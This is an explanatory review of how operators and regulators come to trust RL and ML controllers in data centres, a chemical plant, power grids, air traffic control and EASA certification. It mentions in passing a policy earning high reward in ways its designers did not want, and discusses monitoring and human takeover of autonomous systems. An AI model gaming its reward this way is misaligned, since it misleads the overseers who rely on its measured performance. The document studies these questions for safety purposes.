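*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes deep RL in production-scale data centres as still at an early stage, and cites a tropical facility that saved 5.5% at part load and 3% at full load. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14–21% at another data centre in regular operation. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes Google's system as running across its global fleet since 2016. That does not match Gamble and Gao, who wrote in 2018 of multiple data centres, so the magazine's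 account is weak evidence of how much Google delegates today.

Some operators may doubt the savings. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that published figures are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to savings at another site. The best-known figure is still Google's 40% saving from 2016. Critics faulted it because Google had not submitted it to peer review and others could not reproduce it.

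Distrust of opaque systems may also play a part. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) argues that operators of the largest supercomputers would be reluctant to trust an opaque optimiser. This is the researchers' expectation, and they do not report how many operators have refused one.

*LC-Opt* (2025) proposes introducing a policy gradually. Engineers would first train it in a simulator and test it with real control hardware. They would then run it in "shadow mode", where it receives live data and logs its decisions without carrying them out, so operators can compare them with the existing controller's. Shadow mode is safe, but it shows only where the two disagree. To find out which was right, someone eventually has to let the policy act.

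### Two valves in a chemical plant

At Yokkaichi in Japan, a plant that now belongs to ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, in a distillation column. When the weather changed, conventional controllers could not both keep the liquid level steady and save steam, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. Yokogawa (2022), which supplied the plant's control system, reports that an RL algorithm took over this work for 35 consecutive days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, and that all the product met its specification.

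The project took 18 months. Engineers built a simulator of the column and trained the policy there. They then checked it against past operating data, including its likely behaviour during past problems, and against live data. These checks included whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. The algorithm began moving the valves itself only after that, within fixed limits and with the plant's alarms and interlocks (devices that block dangerous operations) still active. Operators could stop it and return to conventional control.

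Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said that the long review helped operators understand and trust the model. The team retrained the model whenever its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear. This practice may remove good but strange decisions along with bad ones. However, plant staff interviewed in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* say that the algorithm still sometimes moves the valves in ways no human would think of.

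These moves made the operators nervous even after six months of review. One staff member recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask if they could stop the AI. The run continued without a manual takeover, and operators now feel comfortable with the system. When asked about its reliability, a team member put it at 100%, which no record can prove. Four years without a failure amount to about 42 periods of 35 days, so by the rule of three the chance of failure in any one period is below about 7%.

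ENEOS Materials formally adopted the algorithm in March 2023, after running it for almost another year. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the column used 40% less steam than under manual control, and that operators no longer had to make manual inputs. Yokogawa also began to sell the technology as a service. In 2026, Sakura reported more than four years of routine use without problems caused by the model. All these accounts come from the seller or its customer, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage. No one alternated control between the algorithm and the operators, as Luo and colleagues did in their buildings. Still, a company would be unlikely to leave a controller in charge for four years if it regularly spoiled the product.

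The algorithm now runs for long periods without approval, but it still controls very little, moving two valves to hold the liquid within 5% of a target level. Staff would like to narrow this to 2% and to use the algorithm in the plant's polymerisation process, which they expect to be difficult. Sakura's 2026 account still covered only the one column. ENEOS had chosen that column because conventional control did not work there, and Sakura advises against replacing controllers that work. Operators were therefore giving up a tedious manual task, which probably made the algorithm easier to accept.

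### When operators follow the advice

Six months of human review protect a plant only if the reviewers keep thinking about it themselves. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, tested RL-based advice in the simulated control room of a formaldehyde plant. Their system combines an RL agent with an influence diagram, a chart of causes, actions and outcomes based on expert knowledge. The diagram rates each action a by its expected utility,

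EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) · P(h | readings),

where h is a possible cause of the problem, P is its probability given the plant's readings, and U is how good the action would be in that case. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a valve is stuck and a 30% chance that a sensor is faulty. If opening a bypass is worth 10 with a stuck valve and −5 with a faulty sensor, its expected utility is 7 − 1.5 = 5.5. The RL agent earns more reward the closer the process stays to its targets, and it makes the recommendations more specific to the situation.

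The advice improved the operators' performance and reduced their mental workload. But Mietkiewicz and colleagues also found that operators could become too dependent on it and lose some of their awareness of what was happening in the plant. An overlapping team, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), found in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* that similar advice increased awareness, in experiments with 47 participants that also simulated formaldehyde production. It is therefore unclear how serious the problem is. If awareness does fall, an operator who approves each recommendation is a weaker safeguard than they appear, and will be slower to take over when the advice is wrong.

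### Grid agents that must warn before they fail

Grid operators have to deliver power without overloading any line. An overloaded line eventually disconnects itself and its current shifts to other lines, which may overload in turn until customers lose power. Operators can prevent this by changing how the lines connect or how much each power plant produces. Marot, Donnot and colleagues, several of them at the French grid operator RTE, expected humans to stay in charge for the foreseeable future because a grid must be so reliable (*Learning to run a power network with trust*, 2021). They therefore organised a competition for agents that run a grid and warn an operator when they are about to fail. Watching an agent constantly may be more than a person can do, and an operator who can count on such warnings does not have to.

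The agents operated a simulated grid, about a third of a standard test network with 118 nodes, in 24 scenarios of one week each. Every five minutes, they could choose from more than 70,000 distinct actions and could also change production gradually. About once a day, an automated opponent disconnected a line for two to eight hours. A scenario ended early if the grid failed to meet all demand.

The competition treats the operator's attention as a budget. Each alarm uses 1 unit, and the budget recovers by 1.5 units a day up to a maximum of 3. With a full budget, an agent can raise three alarms in a row but must then wait 16 hours for the next. Each alarm must name one of three areas of the grid as the source of the problem.

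An alarm counts if it comes between 60 and 10 minutes before the blackout. Any later, and the operator has no time to study the problem. Any earlier, and the warning is not specific enough. Marot and colleagues define the score of an alarm m minutes before the blackout as

100 × (1 − |35 − m| / 25) × F,

where F is 1 if the alarm names the right area and 0.67 if it doesn't. The best possible alarm comes 35 minutes ahead, names the right area and scores 100. A blackout without a valid alarm scores −200, and a week without a blackout scores 100. The scores they list for single scenarios, however, fit a more lenient version of the formula in which the fraction is squared. An alarm 45 minutes ahead that names the wrong area should get 40 points by the formula as printed, but the list gives it 56, which is 100 × (1 − (10/25)²) × 0.67.

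The final score weights alarms at 0.3 and the cost of running the grid at 0.7. The winner scored 51.94 for alarms and 59.80 for operation, for a total of 57.45. A false alarm loses no points directly and hurts an agent only if the agent later lacks the budget for a real one. No human operator took part, so nobody took over after an alarm. The competition could therefore measure whether a warning came in time, but not whether a person could have used it to prevent the blackout.

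The two best agents each got through 16 of the 24 weeks. In the eight weeks each failed, the winner gave a valid warning five times and the runner-up four times. Judging by the listed scores, only one of these nine warnings named the right area. Some of the good timing was luck, since the agents had used up their alarm budget and would probably have raised another alarm if they could. Marot and colleagues concluded that the agents were not yet trustworthy enough.

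They then tested simple alarm rules on two agents of their own, a passive one that never acts and an active one that uses simulation to look for corrective actions. Neither completed any of the 24 scenarios in the initial test, so each had 24 failures to warn about. A rule that raises an alarm when one line is out and another is overloaded gave a valid warning in 14 scenarios for the passive agent and 10 for the active one. A better rule, which also simulates the loss of further lines, raised these numbers to 21 and 13. The passive agent fails for obvious reasons, while the active agent solves the easy problems and fails on complicated ones, which a simple rule does not predict. If this is true of other systems, an agent's remaining failures become harder to predict as it improves.

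### Why grid engineers still choose the actions

*Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025), written partly by staff of the grid operators RTE and TenneT, reported that engineers in grid control rooms still looked for solutions by hand, checked them in a simulator, and had little access to automated assistants. The industry partners propose an AI system that would recommend ways to relieve overloaded lines and learn from the operators' feedback. So RL agents were not yet everyday advisers on the grid, let alone controllers. For railways, the paper describes operators exploring systems that reschedule trains on their own, while supervisors review the results and adjust priorities.

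RL struggles in large networks because the number of possible actions grows with the number of nodes. Even the small grid in the competition allowed more than 70,000 actions. Unreliability is a more basic obstacle. An agent that fails in eight of 24 simulated weeks is not fit to run a grid alone, even if the opponent made those weeks harsher than real ones, so refusing to delegate to it is not part of the trust gap. But those results are from 2021, and newer agents may do better.

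Better agents would not remove every obstacle. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, draw on earlier research to argue that the work culture of grid control rooms tends to stifle new technology. New tools also create extra work while people get used to them, and users worry about losing their autonomy. The researchers tested a neural network that advises grid operators and does not use RL, but they had only one pilot participant, so the test cannot show how common these attitudes are.

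Taking back control from an agent is also harder on a grid than in a cooling plant. When BCOOLER found no permitted action, control returned at once to the old rules. Marot and colleagues estimate that an operator taking over a grid should ideally have 35 minutes' warning to study the problem. In the scenarios where the best agents gave no valid warning, the grid had often collapsed too soon after losing a high-voltage line for them to give one.

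## Air traffic controllers who rejected their own solutions

Air traffic controllers in an Irish experiment took five or six seconds to decide whether to follow a machine's advice, whereas a grid operator would ideally have 35 minutes to study a problem before taking over from an agent. Like the Go commentators, the controllers were judging single decisions, but no final score could show them afterwards who had been right, because the advice was safe and the alternatives usually were too. The researchers controlled whose solution each controller saw, and later experiments also varied how much the display showed about the reasons for it. This makes it possible to examine whether people refuse advice because they cannot see where it comes from.

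All of this happened in simulators. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) report in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* that no system in operation automates such decisions. Current tools predict flight paths and flag possible conflicts, but do not suggest how to resolve them.

### One conflict, several safe solutions

Controllers keep aircraft at cruising altitude at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Two aircraft are in conflict if they will break both limits unless someone intervenes. Conflict detection means finding such pairs early, and conflict resolution means choosing instructions that will keep them apart, such as a turn, a climb or a change of speed.

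Suppose two aircraft fly at the same height and speed on paths that cross at a right angle. If the second still has d miles to go when the first reaches the crossing, the closest they come to each other is

D = d / √2.

For D to be 5 miles, the second aircraft must be about 7.1 miles behind. At 480 knots, or 8 miles a minute, that is a delay of about 53 seconds. Either aircraft can go first. The controller can delay the other with a turn or a lower speed, turn both slightly, or send one to a different level. A controller who wants 10 miles between them needs twice the delay.

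All these solutions are safe, so when a controller rejects one and uses another, neither the controller nor the system has necessarily made a mistake. The share of advice that controllers reject is therefore a poor measure of the trust gap.

### Advice from a machine that did not exist

*Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes an experiment from a European project called MUFASA. It tested how controllers would respond to a machine that solved conflicts exactly as they did, without needing such a machine. Sixteen controllers from Shannon, in Ireland, first resolved conflicts by hand in two-minute scenarios, each with one planned conflict. They had 2.5 years of experience on average, and three were still in training. All aircraft stayed at the same level, so the controllers could only turn them or change their speed. The researchers rotated the scenarios and renamed the entry and exit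 points to disguise repetitions.

About three weeks later, the same controllers returned and received advice from what they believed was an automated system. Half the advice replayed the controller's own earlier solution. The other half replayed a colleague's solution, which also worked but differed in the choice of aircraft or manoeuvre. The researchers told the controllers that the advice would always resolve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way, and encouraged them to find solutions they preferred. The controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each piece of advice.

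The controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues', and they answered about a second faster when the solution was their own. Conformance, the match between the advice and what the operator would have done, therefore affected both acceptance and response time. But the controllers still rejected 64 of the 256 replays of their own solutions. They said afterwards that they had not recognised the replays as their own.

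Unfamiliar machine reasoning cannot explain those 64 refusals, because the solutions were the controllers' own, or the 43% refusal rate for colleagues' solutions, which also came from trained people. If controllers refused 43% of a learned policy's advice under these conditions, they would be accepting it as often as a colleague's. Opacity may still have contributed, because the advice appeared as a line on a diagram with no reason given. A controller may not have understood why a solution that had made sense three weeks earlier was a good one.

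The amount of traffic affected acceptance about as much as whose solution it was. Controllers accepted 74.6% of the advice in busy scenarios and 57.0% in quiet ones. Westin suspects that they evaluated the advice less fully under time pressure. If that explains the difference, a manager would be wrong to take the higher acceptance rate as a sign of growing trust.

The researchers also varied whether the advice lapsed or took effect if a controller did nothing for 15 seconds. This made no detectable difference, probably because the controllers decided nearly every case themselves before the time ran out.

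### Changed minds and suspicion of machines

Perhaps the controllers rejected their own solutions because they do not always solve the same conflict the same way. They would have to be quite inconsistent for this to explain all the rejections. Suppose they accept all advice that matches what they would do now and reject 43.4% of other advice, the rate at which they rejected their colleagues' solutions. To reject 25% of their own solutions, they would have to change their minds in about 58% of cases (0.25 / 0.434). The real figure could be lower, because a controller who has changed their mind may now prefer the colleague's solution. If there were only two solutions to choose from, it would be about 37%.

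Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested this explanation and two others in their 2015 paper, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. They had 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, solve the same right-angle conflict by hand four times. Seven controllers consistently redirected one aircraft to pass behind the other, four consistently redirected one to pass in front, and three did each twice. But only three consistently picked the same aircraft and turned it to the right. A replay of a single earlier solution could therefore match a controller's general habit but still differ in the details.

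The controllers' stated preferences did not always match their own solutions. Seven of them had consistently solved the conflict by taking aircraft A behind aircraft B. When the researchers asked how they would like to solve it, none chose that solution and four chose the opposite. Westin, Borst and Hilburn conclude that such variation could have caused the 25% of refusals, but their data do not show that it did.

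The second explanation was source bias, judging the same advice differently depending on who supposedly gave it. The researchers gave five experienced controllers advice and attributed it sometimes to a controller and sometimes to automation. The participants rejected only one of 20 pieces of advice, so their decisions could not reveal a bias. In a questionnaire, they rated the supposedly human solutions as slightly safer and more like their own. Two participants also agreed that they had accepted advice they disagreed with. If that is common, acceptance can be as misleading a measure of trust as refusal.

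The experiment with the nine trainees tested the third explanation, the display. A plain version showed which headings were safe at the aircraft's current speed. A richer one showed safe combinations of heading and speed, which made it easier to see which aircraft was causing which conflict. The trainees said the richer display helped them understand the reasons for the advice, but they did not accept more of it. They accepted 14 of 18 solutions based on their own habits and 12 of 18 others. A difference of two answers among nine people is too small to confirm the MUFASA result or cast doubt on it.

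### Advice tuned by reinforcement learning

Neither experiment involved a system that learned. A later European project, MAHALO, built learning systems and tested their advice on controllers in Italy and Sweden. Westin, Borst and colleagues report in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* that the project recruited 34 controllers. The researchers excluded two because of faulty data, leaving 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. These controllers were much more experienced than those in MUFASA, averaging 21 years in Italy and 16.5 in Sweden.

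Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand, with six scenarios repeated six times each. The researchers then prepared three kinds of advice. Personal advice was meant to imitate the individual controller. The researchers tried to train a neural network for each person, but there were too few solutions for it to learn reliably, so they worked out each controller's habits manually from patterns in the repeated solutions. Group advice came from a neural network trained on the solutions of many controllers. It used an image of the conflict to predict which aircraft they would turn and by roughly how many degrees.

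The optimised advice came from an RL agent combined with a conventional algorithm, and it did not account for the controllers' habits. The algorithm treats aircraft somewhat like electric charges, so other traffic repels an aircraft and its destination attracts it. The agent mainly adjusted how far apart the algorithm should keep two aircraft and how far ahead it should look. Its objectives were to avoid losses of separation and keep detours short. RL therefore only tuned a few settings of an algorithm that engineers already understood, so the experiment is weak evidence of how controllers would treat a deep network that chose every turn itself.

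The researchers combined each kind of advice with three levels of transparency. The lowest showed the advised heading as a line. The middle level added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds. The highest also gave an explanation in words, including how far apart the aircraft would be when they passed. Every controller saw all nine combinations in two scenarios, with paths crossing at 68° in one and at 134° in the other. An automated agent handled routine work, such as handing flights over to the next sector, and advised the controllers on the conflict. They could accept or modify its advice, and those in Sweden could also reject it.

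| Scenario | Passing distance in the optimised advice | Controllers' agreement ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68° | 6.6 miles | Optimised advice above personal and group advice |
| Italy, 134° | 7.7 miles | No overall difference, but an effect that varied with the display |
| Sweden, 68° | 10.7 miles | Personal and optimised advice above group advice |
| Sweden, 134° | 10.5 miles | Personal and group advice above optimised advice |

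The results were mixed partly because the researchers gave the RL agent different options to choose from in the two countries, so "optimised" meant different things. In Italy, the advice came early and called for a small turn of about 15°. In Sweden, it came later than most controllers would have acted and left a wider gap between the aircraft. By the formula for a right-angle crossing, a gap of 10.5 miles requires about 60% more delay than one of 6.6 miles.

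The personal advice also imitated controllers poorly, since it was based on only six solutions per scenario and most controllers had varied theirs. In the Italian 68° scenario, controllers changed the passing distance by an average of 0.54 miles in the optimised advice and 1.62 miles in the personal advice. The RL-tuned solution suited them better than the researchers' model of their own habits did. CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the project's official report, adds that all the advice moved only one aircraft, whereas some controllers preferred to turn both slightly.

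Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes an advisory system more acceptable. The Swedish results fit this fairly well, but those from the first Italian scenario contradict it.

### How an explanation can lower agreement

Transparency had no significant main effect. Where it did seem to have an effect, it often lowered agreement with the advice. In the Italian 134° scenario, agreement with group advice rose as the display showed more information, but agreement with personal and optimised advice fell.

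Westin and colleagues attribute this to the passing distance. Controllers have their own preferences about how much space to leave, and the fuller displays made it easier to compare the advice with those preferences. To test this idea, they split the controllers in each scenario into halves by how close their usual distance was to that of the optimised advice. In the Italian 134° scenario with the full explanation, the median change to the advised distance was 0 miles in the half with similar preferences and 2.57 miles in the other half.

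In the Italian 68° scenario, opacity may have helped the system gain acceptance. When the display showed only a line, controllers whose preferences were further from the advice agreed with it more than the others did. With the full explanation, they agreed with it less than the others did, though this second difference was not statistically significant. Some controllers may have agreed only because they could not see what they would have objected to.

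Each half contained only seven or nine people. Seven measures, three displays and four scenarios give 84 comparisons, of which about four would look significant by chance. Westin and colleagues found 11 significant differences, and in ten of them the controllers with similar preferences responded more favourably. The comparisons are not independent, but the overall pattern is probably real even if some individual differences are due to chance.

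In these cases controllers objected to the content of the advice, and explaining it only made their objection easier to notice. CORDIS concludes that transparency should raise agreement with good advice and lower it with bad advice. In conflict resolution, what counts as good advice depends partly on the controller, so the same explanation can reasonably persuade one controller and put off another. Explanations also take time to read, and CORDIS points out that advice can add to controllers' work because they have to compare it with their own plans.

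A smaller experiment, with 16 participants split into two groups, also found that more transparency did not significantly increase acceptance. *Effect of ATC Automation Transparency on Acceptance of Resolution Advisories* compared a display that stated the variables behind the advice with one that let users infer them. Both displays revealed some of the reasoning, so the result does not show how people would have treated a fully opaque system.

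Matching a system's advice to the controller's habits, instead of explaining it, can raise acceptance without improving the advice. Westin warns that personalised systems can influence trust regardless of how well they perform, and the 2015 follow-up acknowledges that they will sometimes reproduce human errors. The follow-up still suggests introducing a new system with familiar advice, then moving towards better but less familiar solutions as trust grows. Controllers would then rely on its unfamiliar solutions because they had liked the familiar ones, which are weak evidence of whether the new ones are good.

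### Pilots who trusted more and checked less

NASA researchers Sadler, Battiste and colleagues got a different result with pilots in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*. They asked 12 airline pilots to act as ground dispatchers. In each scenario, the pilots worked under time pressure to find new places for six aircraft to land. A planning program that did not use RL estimated the risks from the weather, the runways and the state of the aircraft, then recommended a runway.

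At the lowest level of transparency, pilots saw the recommendation with some basic facts. The middle level added the estimated chance of landing on the first attempt, such as 55%, and the highest level added the reasons for this estimate. Pilots' trust rose with each level. They checked the airport information or approach charts behind the recommendation 62–65% of the time at the lowest level, compared with 28–44% at the two higher levels.

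The reasons made little or no difference to how often pilots checked. Most of the change came with the percentage. A learned policy that displayed a chance of success next to each decision might reduce checking in the same way, even if pilots could not see how it worked.

When the estimated risk was high, the pilots still looked at alternatives in about three quarters of cases at every level of transparency. When it was low, they did so in 74% of cases without an estimate and 37–38% with one. According to the paper's abstract, agreement with the recommendations also rose with transparency, but the effect was not statistically significant.

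It is unclear whether the pilots were right to check less. According to the program's calculations, no better runway was ever available, so the experiment did not test what would happen if the estimate was wrong. A pilot who skipped the check because of a mistaken estimate of 90% would be overtrusting the program.

Transparency may have helped in the NASA study and not in MAHALO because the two provided different kinds of information. Pilots wanted to know the chance of a successful landing and had little time to work it out. MAHALO's explanations gave controllers a distance they already had an opinion about. The NASA result is therefore better evidence that opacity can reduce trust, though a single relevant number seems to have solved much of the problem.

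### When controllers want reasons

Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025), in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, asked eight licensed air traffic control officers (ATCOs) from four countries about an imaginary AI adviser. All eight said they would accept advice that matched their own assessment, and seven would not need an explanation. If they disagreed with the advice, most would reject it, and only half definitely wanted to know the reasons. One said there was mostly no need for an explanation after rejecting the advice.

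Explanations would not easily overcome distrust either. Five of the eight controllers saw no need for explanations when they doubted the system, and one said that distrust would make them sceptical of the explanation too. All eight needed explanations to write reports, and seven needed them to justify a decision to a supervisor, although the controllers ranked these tasks among their least important. Six also wanted explanations to learn from the AI, while the other two thought such explanations mattered more after live operations than during them.

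Eight people's answers about an imaginary system may not predict what they would do with a real one, but Fennedy and colleagues also cite two earlier experiments in which controllers preferred the version without explanations. However, in CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, MAHALO's coordinator Stefano Bonelli reports that controllers were open to using the system but less willing to act on its solutions without inspecting them first.

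### Safe runs that failed the exam

Britain's Project Bluebird, which includes the air traffic company NATS, evaluates agents by the standards used for people. Carvell and colleagues gave two agents, Hawk and Falcon, an adapted version of the simulator exam for new NATS trainees. Hawk follows rules its developers wrote with the help of experts, while Falcon searches for efficient plans for all the aircraft together. Neither uses reinforcement learning, but the exam can be given to any kind of agent. Instructors watched each agent control traffic in three half-hour runs and wrote reports, which an assessor used to decide the grades.

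In January 2025 both agents received "Unsatisfactory" for safety, although Falcon had never let two aircraft come too close. Developers then revised Hawk, and in August it passed in controlling, planning and coordination but failed in safety again. The standard requires that aircraft stay apart and that each instruction leave them safe even if no further instruction follows, regardless of the wind or how slowly a pilot responds.

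RL theory values an action on the opposite assumption, that the agent will also choose the later actions. A policy that puts two aircraft on converging paths and always turns one away two minutes later could build up a perfect record, but it would still fail this exam. The examiners' rule protects against a late instruction and lets a person take over at any moment, so failing such a policy would not be mere prejudice. Designers could build the rule into the reward, and Carvell and colleagues plan to develop reward functions from the experts' feedback.

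Judging the method also yields more information from a short test. An agent that lost separation in half of its runs would still have a one in eight chance of completing three without a failure, so three clean runs are weak evidence that an agent is safe. Instructors who examine each instruction can find weaknesses that have not yet caused a failure. They seem able to do this for machines as well as for people. When at least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents, their scores were about as consistent for the agents as for the trainees.

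In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) showed controllers the same two agents at work. The display highlighted which other aircraft had influenced a decision, and for Falcon it also showed the planned routes. This helped the controllers notice faults, such as Hawk allowing for one aircraft catching up with another when their speeds differed by only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". Falcon's complete plans were useful but took more effort to interpret. One controller described becoming steadily more negative as an agent repeated a mistake.

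These findings are preliminary, but they show the difference between transparency and trust more clearly than the acceptance rates do. Procter and colleagues conclude that controllers can still distrust a transparent and safe agent if it falls short of their standards. When controllers are right about the agent's faults, their decision not to rely on it is not part of the trust gap.

Controllers adjust their trust in each other too. Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, observed work in two British operations rooms. Controllers use shortcuts and leave more unsaid with colleagues they know well, but work more formally with new or unfamiliar ones, relying on everyone having passed the same training. They also learn which situations their tools handle badly, and are trained never to rely on tools alone for a decision.

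Procter and Rouncefield expect agents either to recommend actions to a controller or to run a sector while a controller supervises. The second arrangement would delegate far more, but supervisors could lose the skills they need to step in. Under present rules, British controllers must handle traffic for at least 14 hours a month to stay qualified, so supervisors would still have to handle some traffic themselves, even with a fully trusted agent.

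## How aviation regulators approve learned controllers

The air traffic controllers in these experiments accepted or refused advice one conflict at a time, but a regulator decides once for a whole type of equipment, before any airline relies on it. If the regulator refuses, even pilots who want the equipment cannot use it. Europe's regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), published its first guidance on machine learning in 2021 but extended it to RL only in a draft of June 2026.

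### How much authority a system gets

EASA grades AI systems by how much authority people give them. The second issue of its AI concept paper (March 2024) defines Levels 1A to 3B. EASA (2026) adds a Level 0 in a paper written for a conference of aviation authorities.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information in the background | Make all decisions, without using the system directly |
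| 1A | Adds to what a person can perceive | Decide and act |
| 1B | Helps a person choose a decision or action | Decide and act |
| 2A | Can choose and carry out actions that serve a person's goal | Oversee the system fully and can override it at any time |
| 2B | Can do the same while working with the person towards a shared goal | Oversee the system fully and can override it at any time |
| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Monitor from a distance and can step in |
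| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | Take no part |

The advice in the MUFASA experiment would be Level 1B on this scale. BCOOLER, which changed a building's settings every five minutes, would be Level 2 or 3A, depending on how closely the operators watched it.

A system at a low level can still do harm, since a pilot who follows its bad advice could crash. EASA therefore also assigns an assurance level based on how much harm a failure could do. For aircraft equipment, level A is the most critical. Under the 2024 guidance, EASA will at first accept supervised learning, which trains a system on examples with known answers, only at levels below B. It will accept unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns in data without such answers, only at level D.

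EASA says that it has little experience of its guidance in operation, and that nobody has yet worked out how to meet some of the hardest objectives for the most critical functions. It is hard to say whether these limits are part of the trust gap, because no one can yet establish how far such systems could be relied on. EASA plans to revisit the limits as experience grows, but that experience will come from less critical systems. Years of reading runway signs correctly may be weak evidence of how a network would handle an imminent collision.

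### Why learned behaviour is hard to trace

Regulators approve conventional aviation software on the basis of written requirements. Engineers start with a requirement for the whole system, such as a warning when another aircraft comes too close, and break it down until every piece of code has a requirement to fulfil. A reviewer can then trace any piece of code to its purpose and any requirement to the test that checks it.

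A neural network breaks this chain. Its designers can still write the top-level requirement, but training sets the parameters, and no single parameter implements the warning about a close aircraft. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) calls the older framework unsuitable for certifying such systems. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's special condition, *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, likewise treats the existing specifications for small aeroplanes as inadequate for machine learning.

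EASA instead uses "learning assurance", in which reviewers examine the training data or scenarios, how the developers trained and tested the system, and what errors they found and corrected. The developers must show that the system performs as well as required, handles situations it did not encounter in training, and remains reliable in all foreseeable conditions.

RL fits this scheme less easily than supervised learning. Developers can test a supervised system on held-out examples with known answers, but an RL policy has no such answers to check against. Its designers turn the requirement into a reward, and a policy can earn a high reward in ways they did not want. For example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces can capture many and still lose the game. The policy also generates its own training data by acting, usually in a simulator, so a reviewer has to judge the simulator too.

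### From guidance to rules

The 2024 guidance left reinforcement learning (RL) for a later update. EASA's first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, did the same, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper (EASA, 2026) then added RL and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge.

| Document | Date | Learning methods | Levels |
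|---|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Supervised, with first objectives for unsupervised | 1 and 2 |
| NPA 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | Supervised and unsupervised | 1 and 2 |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | Adds RL | Adds 3 |

The concept papers are guidance, but EASA has applied earlier ones to individual projects through special conditions. In September 2026, EASA had not yet responded to public comments on the proposed rules, as Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation. Industry engineers are also drafting ED-324, a standard for machine learning in aircraft equipment, which *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) lists as due on 31 December 2026.

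Nobody can verify every behaviour of a learning system, because there are too many possible inputs. Proposed Issue 03 instead requires developers to declare the conditions the system can handle, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a guide to the proposal's opening chapters. They must also provide evidence that the training data or scenarios represent those conditions correctly and completely, and that the system can handle new cases. The declared conditions partly replace traceability, because a reviewer who cannot trace an action to a rule can at least check that it happened within the range the developers tested.

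For an RL system, this evidence would largely concern the simulator and its scenarios. If BCOOLER were an aircraft system, for example, its developers would have to state how hot a day it can handle and show that its training covered days that hot. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), a research proposal, describes how to organise such evidence into a safety argument. Its example is a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a target without hitting anything.

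At Level 3, nobody watches every action, so Issue 03 proposes that either a person step in when the system raises an alert or a second, independent system monitor it. The first option requires a warning early enough for a person to act on, which Marot and colleagues also asked of their grid agents. The second shifts the problem of evaluation to the independent system.

The draft would also let developers collect experience in "shadow operations", and it would give credit for accidents that a system prevents. Certification has traditionally considered only what happens when equipment fails. Under the proposal, a system that is shown to make flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, unless its failure would be catastrophic. This could narrow the trust gap where a regulator would otherwise reject a system with a better record than the one in service.

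EASA does not plan to let safety-related systems keep learning in operation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency explains that developers must train them offline and introduce each new version through a controlled process. This gives up some possible improvement, but the evidence stays valid because the aircraft uses the same policy that the regulator examined.

### Black boxes and checked outputs

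The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. In Halldale's article, it argues that people must remain the only decision-makers and warns against giving AI systems even limited authority in safety-critical work. It considers "black box" systems unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance if nobody can understand or track how they reach decisions. Taken literally, this would rule out an opaque policy that only gives advice, no matter how good its record is.

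Pilots have jobs to protect, but they would also be on board when a system failed. They argue, with good reason, that after an accident, investigators cannot be sure a repair has removed the cause unless they can find out why the system acted as it did. The developers of KataGo, a Go program, had this problem when they blocked one attack and a slightly different one succeeded.

Pilots already rely on logic that nobody can fully explain. Large airliners worldwide carry TCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. People wrote its rules by hand, yet *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) reports that the justification for some of them has been lost. An engineer can read such a rule in the code and still not know whether it is a good one.

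Aviation professionals as a group seem less opposed than the association. Airport Industry-News' *EASA releases research survey on AI ethics in aviation* gives the average acceptance in an EASA survey as 4.4 out of 7. About two thirds of respondents rejected at least one of the eight proposed uses of AI, according to Agence Europe's *EASA identifies several concerns among aviation professionals regarding introduction of AI*, but that figure includes anyone who rejected only one.

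EASA's 2026 conference paper suggests that an aviation organisation may not need to qualify an AI tool (have it formally approved for its task) if someone fully and independently verifies everything it produces. An engineer could thus test a bracket designed by an opaque program instead of having to understand the program. If the organisation relies on unchecked results in safety-related work, it should have the tool qualified to a standard that matches the risk.

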